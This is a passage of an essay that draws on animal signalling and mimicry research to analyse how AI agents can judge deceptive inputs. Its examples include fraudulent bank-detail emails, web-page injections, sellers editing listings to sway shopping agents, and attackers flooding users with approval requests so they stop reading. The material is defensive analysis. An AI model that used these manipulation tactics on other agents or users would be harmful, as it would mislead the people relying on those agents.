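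The European studies therefore cast doubt on the signal across much of the species' range, but they did not repeat the experiment by Tibbetts and Izzo. A lure can't fight back, so a rival can't discover a mismatch between its face and its behavior. Most of the evidence for punishment comes from Tibbetts and her colleagues, working with American wasps. Green and colleagues also point out that even in American wasps, the links between face, size and dominance have varied between studies or years. The wasps illustrate well how punishment can keep a signal honest when it takes little to produce, but they are weaker evidence that punishment commonly does so.

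### Cover letters after writing became cheap

People have long used writing as a costly signal, because a careful letter takes more effort than a careless one. Language models have removed most of that effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

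To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about the proposal, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another from the same worker got no credit on those five. Scores could range from 0 to 18. They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

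Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the average worker spent about a minute and a half on a proposal. Yet employers could learn a good deal from the proposals. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it scored higher. Employers were as likely to hire a worker whose score was one standard deviation higher as one who asked for $26 less. Favoring higher scores made sense, because workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

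A minute or two of effort could separate good workers from bad ones because each application was worth very little. There were about 29 applicants per job and the average winning price was $113, so the average application brought in less than $4, and the winner still had to do the job. The separation condition implies that when b is that small, a small difference in cost can be enough.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
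|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score of proposals written with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Did the score predict a five-star result? | Yes | No |

Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer to write had lower scores. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use them to tell who had made an effort, even though effort still predicted good work.

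Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals disappeared as a signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Better workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers can compare little except prices. Workers' ratings and other visible details accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were a poor substitute for proposals. The simulation assumed that proposals carry no information, but in 2024 real employers still gave them about 58% as much weight, measured in dollars, as they did before ChatGPT.

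An AI agent that reads a detailed product guide or a tailored message has the same problem as these employers. The detail may be useful, but it is no longer evidence that someone put effort into it, because an attacker can now tailor a message to each agent for almost nothing.

### Puzzles and fees

If writing no longer takes effort, a receiver can demand another kind of effort. In a proof-of-work scheme, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the receiver accepts the message. For example, it might have to find a number that, when combined with the message and put through a standard scrambling function, gives a result that starts with 20 zeros in binary. The only known method is to keep trying numbers, which takes about a million attempts on average, but the receiver can check the answer by running the function once.

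In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed reducing junk email by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. A person who sends ten emails a day would barely notice a delay of a few seconds, while a spammer who sends millions would need a great deal of computing power. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to hold back spammers who use hijacked computers. They compared the answers with records from a large internet provider and found that puzzles hard enough to stop the spammers would also have stopped a significant number of legitimate senders.

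Suppose the puzzle takes ten seconds. A charity with 100,000 subscribers and one computer would need more than 11 days to send its newsletter. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 86 million messages a day, and the owners of those computers would pay for the electricity. The puzzle costs the spammer less than it costs the charity, which is the reverse of what the separation condition requires.

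Puzzles came back into use in 2025, when programs collecting text for AI companies began to overload small websites. That January, the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can load a page. In March, administrators of the GNOME software project reported that only about 3% of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours had passed the test. But by August, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers were solving the puzzles.

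Many crawlers failed Anubis's puzzles at first because they did not run the puzzle program at all. The amount of computation required probably contributed little to this early success. At Anubis's usual setting, a puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts. A processor core that makes five million attempts a second would solve one in about 13 milliseconds, and a million of them in under four hours. Once operators fixed their crawlers to run the program, the puzzles took them very little computing time, while people with old phones still had to wait.

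Money is harder to steal than computing time, and agents can already pay small sums online. Xiong and colleagues mention x402, a system that lets a program pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. But a flat fee, like a puzzle, is the same for everyone, so it separates honest senders from deceptive ones only when the honest ones have more to gain. A fee of five cents per message would stop a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each, but not someone with a 1% chance of tricking an agent into sending $50,000, because that attempt is worth $500 on average.

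A fee may also drive away the most useful senders. A customer who warns others about a faulty heater gains almost nothing if an agent believes the warning, so b is close to zero and even a small fee is too much. The heater's manufacturer gains from every sale and would be willing to pay. An agent that listened only to senders who had paid would therefore hear more from those with something to sell.

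### Deposits that a deceiver loses

A deposit comes closer to what happens to a bluffing wasp. The sender puts up money and gets it back unless someone shows that the signal was false. Suppose the deposit is $200 and tying it up costs the sender $1. If a deceiver loses the deposit 60% of the time and an honest sender wrongly loses it 1% of the time, the average cost is $121 for the deceiver and $3 for the honest sender. An honest sender who expects to gain $20 will still pay the deposit. It will deter a deceiver who expects to gain $50, but not one who expects to gain $500.

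Could the receiver just ask for a larger deposit? That depends on how accurately someone can judge which signals were false. Leaving aside the cost of tying up the money, a deposit L keeps honest senders in and deceivers out when wL is less than the honest sender's gain and tL is more than the deceiver's. Some size of deposit will satisfy both conditions only if

(deceiver's gain) / (honest sender's gain) < t/w.

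With the figures above, t/w is 60, so a large enough deposit can deter deception that is up to 60 times as profitable as honest business. If the judge confiscates 20% of honest deposits by mistake, t/w is only 3. When deception is more profitable than that, any deposit large enough to deter the deceivers drives the honest senders away first. Deposits therefore postpone the problem of telling genuine signals from fakes to a time when more evidence may be available, but somebody still has to pay to gather it.

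The deposit also has to cover everything a deceiver can gain before losing it. A false listing that earns $50 from each of 1,000 agents brings in $50,000, so the loss of a $200 deposit would do little to deter its author. A marketplace could require a separate deposit for each sale, but an honest seller with many customers would then have to tie up a lot of money.

A bluffing wasp is present when its rival attacks, but an online deceiver can disappear before anyone notices the fraud and return under another name. The receiver therefore needs to hold the penalty in advance, as a deposit. An agent that has lost money to a deceiver also has little to gain from pursuing it, whereas a wasp that beats a bluffer gains rank. A marketplace could give the forfeited deposit to the victim, which would reward reporting fraud but also making false accusations.

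Little evidence exists on how deposits work for AI agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a review of research on blockchain-based agent networks, describes most of the work as proposals for particular protocols or designs, or as isolated prototypes.

### What each demand costs a deceiver

In 2025 Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong compared how protocols for AI agents establish trust. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) lists their six categories as brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A brief is a credential that others can verify, and a stake is a deposit. The separation condition roughly shows how each category affects honest and deceptive senders.

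| Category | What the receiver relies on | Cost to an honest sender | Cost to a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sender's description of itself | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Brief | A verifiable credential | Applying for it | Deceiving or bribing the issuer |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of a particular fact | Some computation | Prohibitive if the fact is false |
| Stake | A deposit | Tying up money, and a small risk of losing it | The deposit, if caught |
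| Reputation | The sender's record | Time spent building the record | Little, where ratings are easy to fake |
| Constraint | Limits on what the sender can do | Some lost usefulness | Loss of the most harmful options |

Honest and deceptive senders can make a claim equally easily, so a claim alone doesn't help a receiver tell them apart. Proof comes closest to the ideal signal, which is easy for honest senders to produce and impossible for others. A company could, for example, prove that a particular AI model produced a particular answer. But the proof would cover only the computation, not whether its inputs were true. Senders usually can't offer this kind of proof for the facts an agent most needs, such as whether a hotel is clean.

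Hu and Rong concluded that no single mechanism is enough, and recommended proof and stake for actions that could do serious harm. The agent registry ERC-8004 follows a similar principle. According to Xiong and colleagues, its designers intended ratings for low-risk tasks and proposed stronger checks for riskier ones, such as having others repeat the work with their own deposits at risk, or running it on a processor that certifies which program it ran.

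Wasps also save their testing for contests that matter. The stakes vary for an agent too. A marketplace that handles large payments could reasonably refuse sellers who put up no deposit. But on the open web, most people who write honest pages gain nothing when an agent believes them, and they would not put up even a small deposit. An agent that required one would lose nearly all of those pages, and the remaining pages would come mostly from people who expected to profit from its trust.

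## Predators that test suspicious prey: paying to check before acting

When senders won't make the effort to prove that their signals are honest, a receiver can spend its own effort checking them. Many toxic insects have conspicuous colors that warn predators away (biologists call such prey aposematic), and harmless mimics have the same colors. Some birds pick up these insects carefully and taste them, which lets them swallow the harmless ones and drop the toxic ones.

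In 1994 the zoologist Tim Guilford used this behavior, which he called "going slow", to explain why warning colors persist despite cheating. Toxins often take substantial resources to make or collect. An insect that has its species' colors but little toxin saves those resources, so such cheats should spread until the colors no longer indicate toxicity. Guilford argued that the colors can persist if they merely make predators cautious. A cautious predator tastes an insect before swallowing it, so it releases well-defended insects and eats the cheats.

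For this to work, birds must be able to taste how well defended an insect is. In *Avian predators taste-reject aposematic prey on the basis of their chemical defence*, Skelhorn and Rowe (2006) found that birds rejected prey on taste alone, and that the amount of defensive chemical affected whether they ate it. Skelhorn and Rowe (2005) gave chicks colored crumbs and found that they rejected a larger proportion of crumbs with a rare defensive chemical than of crumbs with a common one. Other researchers gave chicks green crumbs, some of them bitter, and found that the birds' tasting depended on how many of the green crumbs were harmless. Conspicuous color also seems to make birds more cautious. Chicks that attacked bad-tasting waxmoth larvae tended to reject them more often when the larvae were conspicuous than when they were camouflaged.

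### What a closer look can reveal

A predator risks less by looking at prey than by tasting it, but evolution has shaped a mimic's appearance to mislead. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a mimic must resemble a wasp to be protected. They scanned real flies and wasps and printed life-sized insects that were 25%, 50% or 75% of the way from fly to wasp. They attached these to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge. Dishes with a wasp on the lid were empty, and all the others held a mealworm. Wild great tits could open the dishes in any order, so a mimic counted as well protected if the birds opened its dish late.

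At first the birds had no preference between flies and wasps. After three weeks of training with only those two, 88% of the first 15 dishes opened at each feeder had flies on them. The team then added the mimics, and within about ten days the birds were opening all of them before the wasps. They could tell even the 75% mimics from wasps, though to a human eye these mimics look more like the common wasp than any living hoverfly does. A bird that avoids a crude hoverfly in the wild may therefore see the difference but decide that the meal is not worth the risk, whereas a mistake in the experiment wasted only a little time.

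Other predators were easier to fool. Mantises and crab spiders treated a 50% mimic much like a wasp, while jumping spiders did so only with a 75% mimic. These results come from just eight mantises, nine jumping spiders and 50 crab spiders, and the team trained them differently from the birds. In a separate account of the project, Taylor, Davidson and colleagues explain that the crab spiders ignored the printed insects until a motor moved them.

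The team varied color, size, pattern and shape separately and timed how long 30 chicks hesitated before attacking, to find out which features birds check. The median hesitation was 0.86 seconds for a fly and 1.28 for a wasp. Wasp-like color made the chicks hesitate most. Size came next, although the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 millimeters. Pattern and shape mattered less, so a mimic can match a wasp poorly in those and still be protected.

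An AI agent that judges a website by its design and tone has a similar weakness, because a deceiver can copy both. Tasting is a better check because it tests for the toxin that the colors advertise.

### When a check pays

Suppose a share p of signals is fake and acting on a fake loses L. A check costs k and catches a share s of the fakes. If it never rejects a genuine signal, checking is better than trusting every signal when

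p · s · L > k.

With p = 0.01, s = 0.9, L = 1,000 and k = 2, the left side is 9, which is the average loss each check prevents. Subtracting k leaves a net gain of 7 per check. With the same s, L and k, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one signal in 450 is fake. If p were instead eight in a million, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for injections on web pages, checking would be worthwhile only if L were above about 278,000.

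A bird that believes a false warning misses a meal, so L is the value of the meal. The bird can also ignore the colors and eat everything. If swallowing a toxic insect does harm T, and tasting always reveals the toxin, tasting is better than eating everything when (1 − p)T > k. Suppose a meal is worth 10, a toxic insect does 10 units of harm, and k, the loss from tasting, is 3. Tasting is then the best policy when between 30% and 70% of the insects are mimics. Below 30%, the bird should avoid all the insects, and above 70%, it should eat them all.

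He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, tested whether how often wild birds taste and reject prey depends on how reliable the prey's warning signal is. They put out 4,800 mealworms on colored squares in 12 parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. They injected some with bitter quinine and the rest with water, varying the harmless share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. They counted partly eaten mealworms as tasted and rejected. In both cities, birds tasted and rejected the most mealworms when 40% or 60% were harmless.

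Each share of bitter mealworms was tried in only one park per city, so differences between parks could explain some of the pattern, though its appearance in both cities makes this less likely. When rejections were measured as a share of the mealworms that birds attacked, He and colleagues found the pattern they expected only in Kyoto. In Nanning, the rejected share was highest when every mealworm was bitter and lowest when none was, as would happen if birds always tasted the mealworms and dropped the bitter ones.

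The losses from checking prey also depend on the predator. Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe (2016), in *Learning about aposematic prey*, note that sampling takes time and energy and exposes a predator to unknown amounts of toxin. They also describe experiments in which hungry starlings ate more of the prey they knew to be toxic. A bird may gain more from sampling if it expects to meet the same kind of prey again, because it can reuse what it learns.

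A predator that never samples suspicious prey can keep making the same mistake. In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein (2021) trained a statistical classifier to tell ants from edible animals by their walking paths. The classifier recognized 74% of ant mimics as prey when its training included mimics, and 56% when it didn't. But training with mimics also raised the share of ants it mistook for prey from 3% to 47%. A predator that ants can seriously hurt might therefore do better if it never samples mimics.

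McLean and Herberstein also simulated predators that learned only from what they attacked. These predators came to attack more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of the prey, but 58% when mimics made up only 5%. An agent that refuses every doubtful page has the same difficulty, because it never learns which ones were genuine.

### Checks an AI agent can make

An agent that pays a company's bills may receive an email that gives new bank details for a supplier. Suppose, as in the worked example, that one such email in 100 is fraudulent, a fraudulent payment loses $1,000, and a call to the supplier costs $2 and exposes 90% of frauds. The agent should then make the call, because doing so saves an average of $7 per email after the cost of the call.

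A call confirms the request through another channel. For a public fact, such as a company's address, checking an independent source may be enough and takes only seconds. But a lookup carries some risk, as tasting prey does, because the agent has to read another page that may contain adversarial content. That risk belongs in k along with the time and computation.

The agent can also try a step where it can undo the result. For example, it might install an unfamiliar program on a disposable copy of a computer, with no private files or internet connection, and watch what happens. This is the closest equivalent to tasting, since it tests the program instead of the maker's description. A clean trial doesn't prove the program is safe, because some malicious programs can detect a test and do nothing harmful until it is over. Some steps, such as sending someone a password, have no safe trial because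 the agent can't undo them.

Agents don't always use a check that is available to them. The models that Robinson and colleagues tested could have rated each suggestion with little extra work, but they often followed misleading ones unless the harness made them rate suggestions first. With the harness, they recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 percentage points they had lost to misleading advice, so s in the rule was about 0.9.

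The harness also made the models reject good advice, which the simple rule leaves out. If a check wrongly rejects a share w of genuine signals, and each such rejection loses R, it pays only when

p · s · L > k + (1 − p) · w · R.

In the bank-details example, suppose the call wrongly blocks 2% of genuine changes and each delay costs $50. The right side rises from $2 to about $3, so the call is still worthwhile. If the call blocked 20% of genuine changes, the right side would be $11.90, and the agent would do better to pay without calling.

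Telling a model to check may add little if it has nothing to consult. When Basta and colleagues instructed models to be careful, this mainly raised the models' skepticism threshold, because reviewing their own answers gave them no new evidence. In the customer support test, the code gave them evidence about the request itself, and most models relied on it.

### Asking the user too often

The user often knows things that the agent can't learn from any website, such as whether they meant to change suppliers. But each request for approval takes some of the user's attention, and a user who receives too many may start to approve them without reading. Psychologists have found a related problem in visual searches, such as checking X-rayed luggage for weapons: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most requests from a working agent are harmless, so the person approving them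 may similarly miss the few that are harmful.

This means s is not fixed. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and ten of them are payments. Each payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and a fraudulent payment that goes through loses the user $1,000. The other actions are harmless. If the agent asks only about payments, the user might spend $2 worth of time reading each request carefully and catch 90% of frauds. The requests would then prevent an average loss of $90 a day and cost $20. If the agent asks about all 200 actions, the user might spend only 20 cents' worth of time on each and catch 20% of frauds. The requests would then prevent an average loss of $20 a day and cost $40, so asking about everything is worse than never asking.

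The great tits may have reacted similarly to a tiring task. In a second experiment, Taylor and colleagues gave birds many mimics that were hard to tell from wasps. The birds' strong preference for the fly weakened over about ten days, and the researchers suggest that telling the insects apart was too difficult to be worth the effort. The birds lost little by being less selective because the mimics all held food, but a user who stops reading approval requests may lose much more.

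An attacker could exploit this fatigue by making an agent send many harmless requests before a harmful one, which would be one of the human-in-the-loop traps that Franklin and colleagues describe. Developers can ask the user only about actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse, and let ordinary software allow or block the rest by fixed rules, as CaMeL does. The request should also show the actual account number and amount. If it shows only the agent's summary, a fooled agent may pass the deception on to the user.

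### When the deceiver controls the answer

A harmless insect can copy a wasp's colors without becoming dangerous. To fool a predator that tastes it, the insect would have to taste bad, which would make it poor food even if it were not toxic. Online, a deceiver can often supply both the signal and the evidence that seems to confirm it. An email with new bank details may include a phone number for confirming them, and the person who answers may be the fraudster.

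If c is the chance that the deceiver controls what the agent consults, and such a check never catches the fake, the rule becomes

p · (1 − c) · s · L > k.

With the earlier numbers, the check is no longer worth making when c is above about 78%. The check can also do harm by making the agent underestimate the risk. If an independent check catches 90% of fakes and passes every genuine signal, a pass lowers the chance of fraud from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the fraudster answers the phone, the chance is still at least 1%, ten times the agent's estimate. An agent that allows larger payments after a successful check would then be worse off than if it had never called.

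The agent should therefore choose whom to ask without relying on the message it is checking. It can call the number on an old contract, which a fraudster could not have changed by sending an email. A search engine is less dependable, because if an attacker invents a product with an unusual name, a search for it may return only the attacker's own pages. An attacker can also plant several fakes that support one another. When no record predates the signal, as with a new seller, the agent may have to use a trial it can undo or limit how much it could lose.

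## Fireflies, fish and exploited preferences: correcting a sensory weakness

Animals check a signal only if they have reason to doubt it. Some deceivers avoid raising doubt by triggering a response that evolved for another purpose and is nearly always correct. Biologists call this sensory exploitation.

Male fireflies look for mates by flashing as they fly, then head for a female that glows in answer. Females of several *Photuris* species also answer males of other species and eat those that come close enough. The meal supplies defensive chemicals that *Photuris* fireflies can't make themselves, according to *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024).

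The *Photuris* female imitates a specific signal, the glow of her prey's own females. Other senders exploit a broader preference. Female guppies generally prefer males with larger, brighter orange spots, and Rodd and colleagues (2002) present evidence that this preference is a side effect of a bias toward the color orange. In several species of splitfins, small freshwater fish from central Mexico, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When the tail moves, the band looks like a wriggling insect larva, and some fish bite it.

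### Becoming less responsive

A receiver can defend itself by raising its skepticism threshold so that it responds less to the exploited stimulus. In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice argued that this defense drives the evolution of elaborate courtship displays. In their theory, as *Chase-Away Sexual Selection in Crickets* explains, a male trait first exploits a bias females already have and leads them to mate in ways that are bad for them. Selection then favors females that find the trait less attractive, which in turn favors males with a more exaggerated version of it. They called this cycle chase-away selection. Rowe and colleagues (2005) note that if resistance itself harms females, their reproductive success may decline as the cycle continues.

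Rice had already shown in 1996 that males can gain when females cannot adapt. He let male fruit flies evolve for 30 to 40 generations while preventing the females from evolving (described in Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002, *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*). The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, but females kept with them died at a higher rate. The experiment is good evidence of a continuing conflict between the sexes, but it did not show that the males gained by exploiting a sensory bias.

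Chase-away selection also predicts that females will be least attracted to an ornament in species where it is most elaborate. In experiments with splitfins, females' feeding responses to the ornament fit this pattern, but their mating responses did not.

### Separating food from mates

In *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*, Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005) compared six splitfin species whose males range from having no yellow tail band to having a very conspicuous one. They first let females choose between two males of their own species, one with a conspicuous band (natural or painted on) and one with a plainer tail. Females of all six species spent more time beside the male with the conspicuous band, even in species whose males normally lack one. The preference therefore probably existed before the band did.

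The researchers then showed fish the tails of males from species with conspicuous bands and counted the bites. Fish from species without a conspicuous band bit the yellow tails. In one of these species, fish given a choice between a yellow tail and a damselfly larva attacked the tail first. Fish from species with elaborate bands seldom bit. Across the six species, the feeding response was weaker in those with more conspicuous bands, but females' attraction to banded males remained strong.

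Females in the banded species thus seem to have separated two responses that the same stimulus once triggered together. If they had become less responsive to anything small, yellow and wriggling, they would have missed real larvae too. In *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) found a reason for the change: an ornament that looks like food interferes with females' feeding.

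The separation is incomplete, and the 2005 experiments could not establish how it works. Females may have learned or evolved to tell the band from a larva (higher sensitivity, d′), or they may need a stronger stimulus before they bite (a change in bias, c). One species ignored its own males' bands but bit the more conspicuous bands of another species, as we would expect if it needed a stronger stimulus. In pilot trials, another species often bit the band when a damselfly larva was also present.

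Macías Garcia and Ramirez also propose that the band has become an honest signal of male quality because having it harms the male. In outdoor ponds, males of one species had lost about 5 square millimeters from the banded area of their tails, compared with 1.6 from the same area in females, which lack the band. Males that regrew more tail tissue also lost more weight. But the study did not test whether the damage harms weak males more than strong ones, as the handicap principle requires, or whether choosing a banded male benefits a female's offspring.

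At least in simulations, food and mating preferences separate easily. *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (Fuller, 2009) used artificial neural networks, programs loosely modeled on nerve cells, to represent females that choose both food and mates. Selection on the networks' food preferences had only small and inconsistent effects on their mating preferences, and the two could evolve in different directions.

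### Waiting for a second cue

Sea lampreys, eel-shaped fish that swim up rivers to breed, use a second cue to tell apart two sources of the same smell. Migrating females follow the odor of lamprey larvae to streams where young lampreys can grow. Mature males attract females with 3kPZS, one of the compounds in that odor. A female ready to spawn has only a few days to find a mate, and she would waste them by swimming toward larvae. She avoids this by responding to another compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, and males release very little PZS. When the water contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS, 3kPZS no longer attracts her.

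*Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether females also make this distinction earlier, during migration. The researchers released females in a river below an island. They added the two compounds to the water on both sides, in the proportions typical of males on one side and of larvae on the other. Of 140 females, only 31 swam far enough to choose a side, and they showed no clear preference. When the researchers used the complete natural odors instead, migrating females preferred the larval odor, probably because it contains other attractive compounds.

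A migrating female loses little by following a male's scent, since males also gather in streams suitable for breeding. The lampreys therefore seem to use the second cue only at the stage when a mistake would do much harm. However, the main test included only 31 females, so it could have missed a moderate preference.

Male fireflies also seem to wait for more evidence before they approach. In the summer of 2023, Maquitico and colleagues watched hunting *Photuris* females in a Mexican forest for nearly 57 hours. Males of the prey species often hovered within a meter of a hunting female for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer. Those that landed usually walked toward her slowly, and when she moved toward them, they suddenly dropped several centimeters. The males approached females of their own species more directly.

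The female caught a male in only 9 of 92 observation sessions. Many females attracted several males in a session, so the risk to each male was even lower. In earlier observations of another *Photuris* species, capture rates were 4%, 9%, 20% and 54% for four kinds of prey. The males' caution could explain why most hunts failed, but nobody has compared cautious males with bold ones. The researchers could also have missed some females that caught a male early in the evening.

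Caution takes time and energy that a male could use to court real females, and it helps only if he learns something in the extra minutes. The *Photuris* female is much larger than the females she imitates, and she presses her lantern against a leaf, possibly to hide its size. A male that keeps watching from the air may get a better look at her.

### Why biases persist

Male fireflies keep approaching glows because, on average, they gain more by doing so than they lose to *Photuris*. This explains why receivers keep responding, but not why they sometimes prefer an exaggerated stimulus to the real thing.

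In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak proposed that such preferences are a by-product of learning to recognize anything. They trained a small neural network to accept a simple picture of a long-tailed bird, representing a male of the right species, and to reject one with a short tail. The network then responded even more strongly to some tails longer than any in the training pictures. Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition systems inevitably have such biases, and that males evolve exaggerated traits to exploit them.

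Later researchers found that the biases depended heavily on the training. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, repeated the 1993 experiment with the same kind of network and the same pictures. His networks responded most strongly to the picture of the correct male, and he blamed the original result on poorly chosen training procedures. However, when he simulated receivers that had to learn the signal afresh in each generation, senders evolved more exaggerated signals than when receivers inherited the ability to recognize it.

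Enquist and Arak had also reported in 1994 that networks prefer symmetrical patterns because a receiver has to recognize objects from different angles. Their simulated network saw each pattern in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. Bullock and Cliff copied this arrangement in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals* and got the same result. But when they used 16 orientations, the patterns evolved toward a single color. A pattern that repeats every quarter turn looks the same in all four of the original orientations, while a plain one looks much the same in any orientation. The networks preferred uniformity, and using only four orientations had made this look like a preference for symmetry.

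Other critics argued that such small neural networks are too unlike animal brains to explain animals' preferences for exaggerated features. These objections weaken the claim that every recognition system has the same built-in biases, but they do not affect the evidence from real animals. For example, an oystercatcher, a shorebird, may choose to incubate an artificial egg much larger than its own.

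Enquist and colleagues later made a more general argument that does not depend on any particular bias. Suppose a receiver chooses how much effort, x, to put into responding to a sender. The sender gains x, and the receiver gains

x − x².

The receiver does best at x = 0.5, but the sender always benefits from more effort. In simulations where senders had only one possible appearance, receivers settled at 0.5. When senders could evolve different appearances, they kept finding ones that drew more effort than was good for the receivers. Selection can correct a receiver's response only to appearances that senders currently use. Responses to other appearances drift at random, and some become too strong. A sender that happens to evolve one of those appearances does well until receivers adapt.

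A receiver could avoid this problem only with a separately tuned response to every possible stimulus. That is impossible even for a simple eye with 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, because it can receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns. Real receivers have to generalize from what they have met before. When Enquist and colleagues gave their simulated receivers a neural network that generalized, senders gained less but still got more than 0.5. Giving the receivers more visual receptors made them easier to exploit on average, because senders had more kinds of stimulus to try. They argue that adding a part to correct a bias has the same drawback, since the new part will have biases too.

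When the researchers stopped receivers from evolving in the simulations, senders became better at exploiting them. Receivers evolved the best response when only they could evolve. An AI model is in the weaker position between updates, because its responses stay the same while people trying to influence it can keep revising their text.

### What shopping agents prefer

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make an image-recognition network misidentify a picture. Training a network on these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, makes similar ones less effective, but it often makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker can then search for changes that the training did not cover, much as males in the chase-away theory evolve a new exaggeration once females resist the old one.

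Sellers can influence a user's AI shopping agent with less precise changes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three AI models to buy something suitable for a typical person, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

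To separate these influences, they gave each product j a score, Uⱼ, that adds up the effects of its position, tags, price and other features. The chance that the agent chooses product j is then

e^(Uⱼ) / [e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈)].

Under this formula, if two products differ only in position, the ratio of their chances of being chosen depends only on the position effects. The published estimates imply the following choices among eight identical products. Without position effects, each position would get 12.5% of the choices.

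| Model | Chosen from the top row | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favored products with an "Overall Pick" tag and avoided those marked "Sponsored". They also preferred lower prices and better ratings, as a sensible shopper would, but sometimes missed small differences. When eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures do not describe the agents people use now.

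Sellers can profit from such preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve a product's description. One round of small edits significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. That is considerable in a shop with eight products, where the average share is 12.5%. Some of the edits may have helped buyers by making a good product easier to recognize, so higher sales don't necessarily mean that the agents chose worse products.

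A seller may also profit by answering first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study of Magentic Marketplace, a simulated marketplace where agents' preference for the first proposal they received gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. It also cites evidence that some language models are prone to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A seller could exploit this by listing a worse version of the product it wants agents to buy.

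An agent may also favor a product because of who offers it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies agents that find items through their own web searches. To isolate the influence of the source, it compares items that satisfy the user's request equally well, accounts for their positions, and swaps the displayed source names without changing the content. It also cites work showing that agents favor certain providers' software tools over others that do the same job.

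Many of these preferences are probably useful most of the time. Real shops often put the best matches for a search at the top, and a well-known source may have a good reputation to protect. Positions in the mock shop were random and so unrelated to quality, but in a real shop, an agent that ignored position completely might lose useful information along with the bias.

### Correcting the preferences

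In the chase-away theory, females become less responsive to the signal that exploits them. The simplest way to attempt the same with an agent is to tell it to ignore position, but Allouah and colleagues found that this instruction did not significantly reduce the effect of position. Strong position effects also remained when they replaced the visual page with a plain ranked list of product data.

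An instruction to prioritize price worked better in some respects. In one comparison, a product in the top row was almost twice as likely to be chosen as an identical one in the bottom row without the instruction, and about 20% less likely with it. The advantage of a badge fell from nearly ninefold to about 1.3-fold. But the weight the agent gave to ratings also fell by about three quarters. This might suit a user who only wants the cheapest product, but it would hurt one who also cares about quality.

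The instruction therefore replaced a preference for the top row with a weaker preference for the bottom row. Even less predictably, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. These changes show that a developer cannot assume a correction for one model will work on the next, or that reducing one preference will leave the others unchanged. They do not show that every correction creates a new bias of equal strength.

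A developer can also control what the model sees, which no firefly or fish can do. Software could shuffle the products before the agent reads them, so that no seller could buy a good position. This would be fair to sellers but would not fully restore the agent's judgment. Suppose an agent would choose the better of two products 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) if position had no effect. Suppose also that one position multiplies a product's odds by 8.7 relative to the other, as the top left does relative to the bottom right for GPT-4.1. The agent would then choose the better product 96% of the time when it was in the good position and 26% when it was in the bad one. With random shuffling, the average would be 61%, still below 75%.

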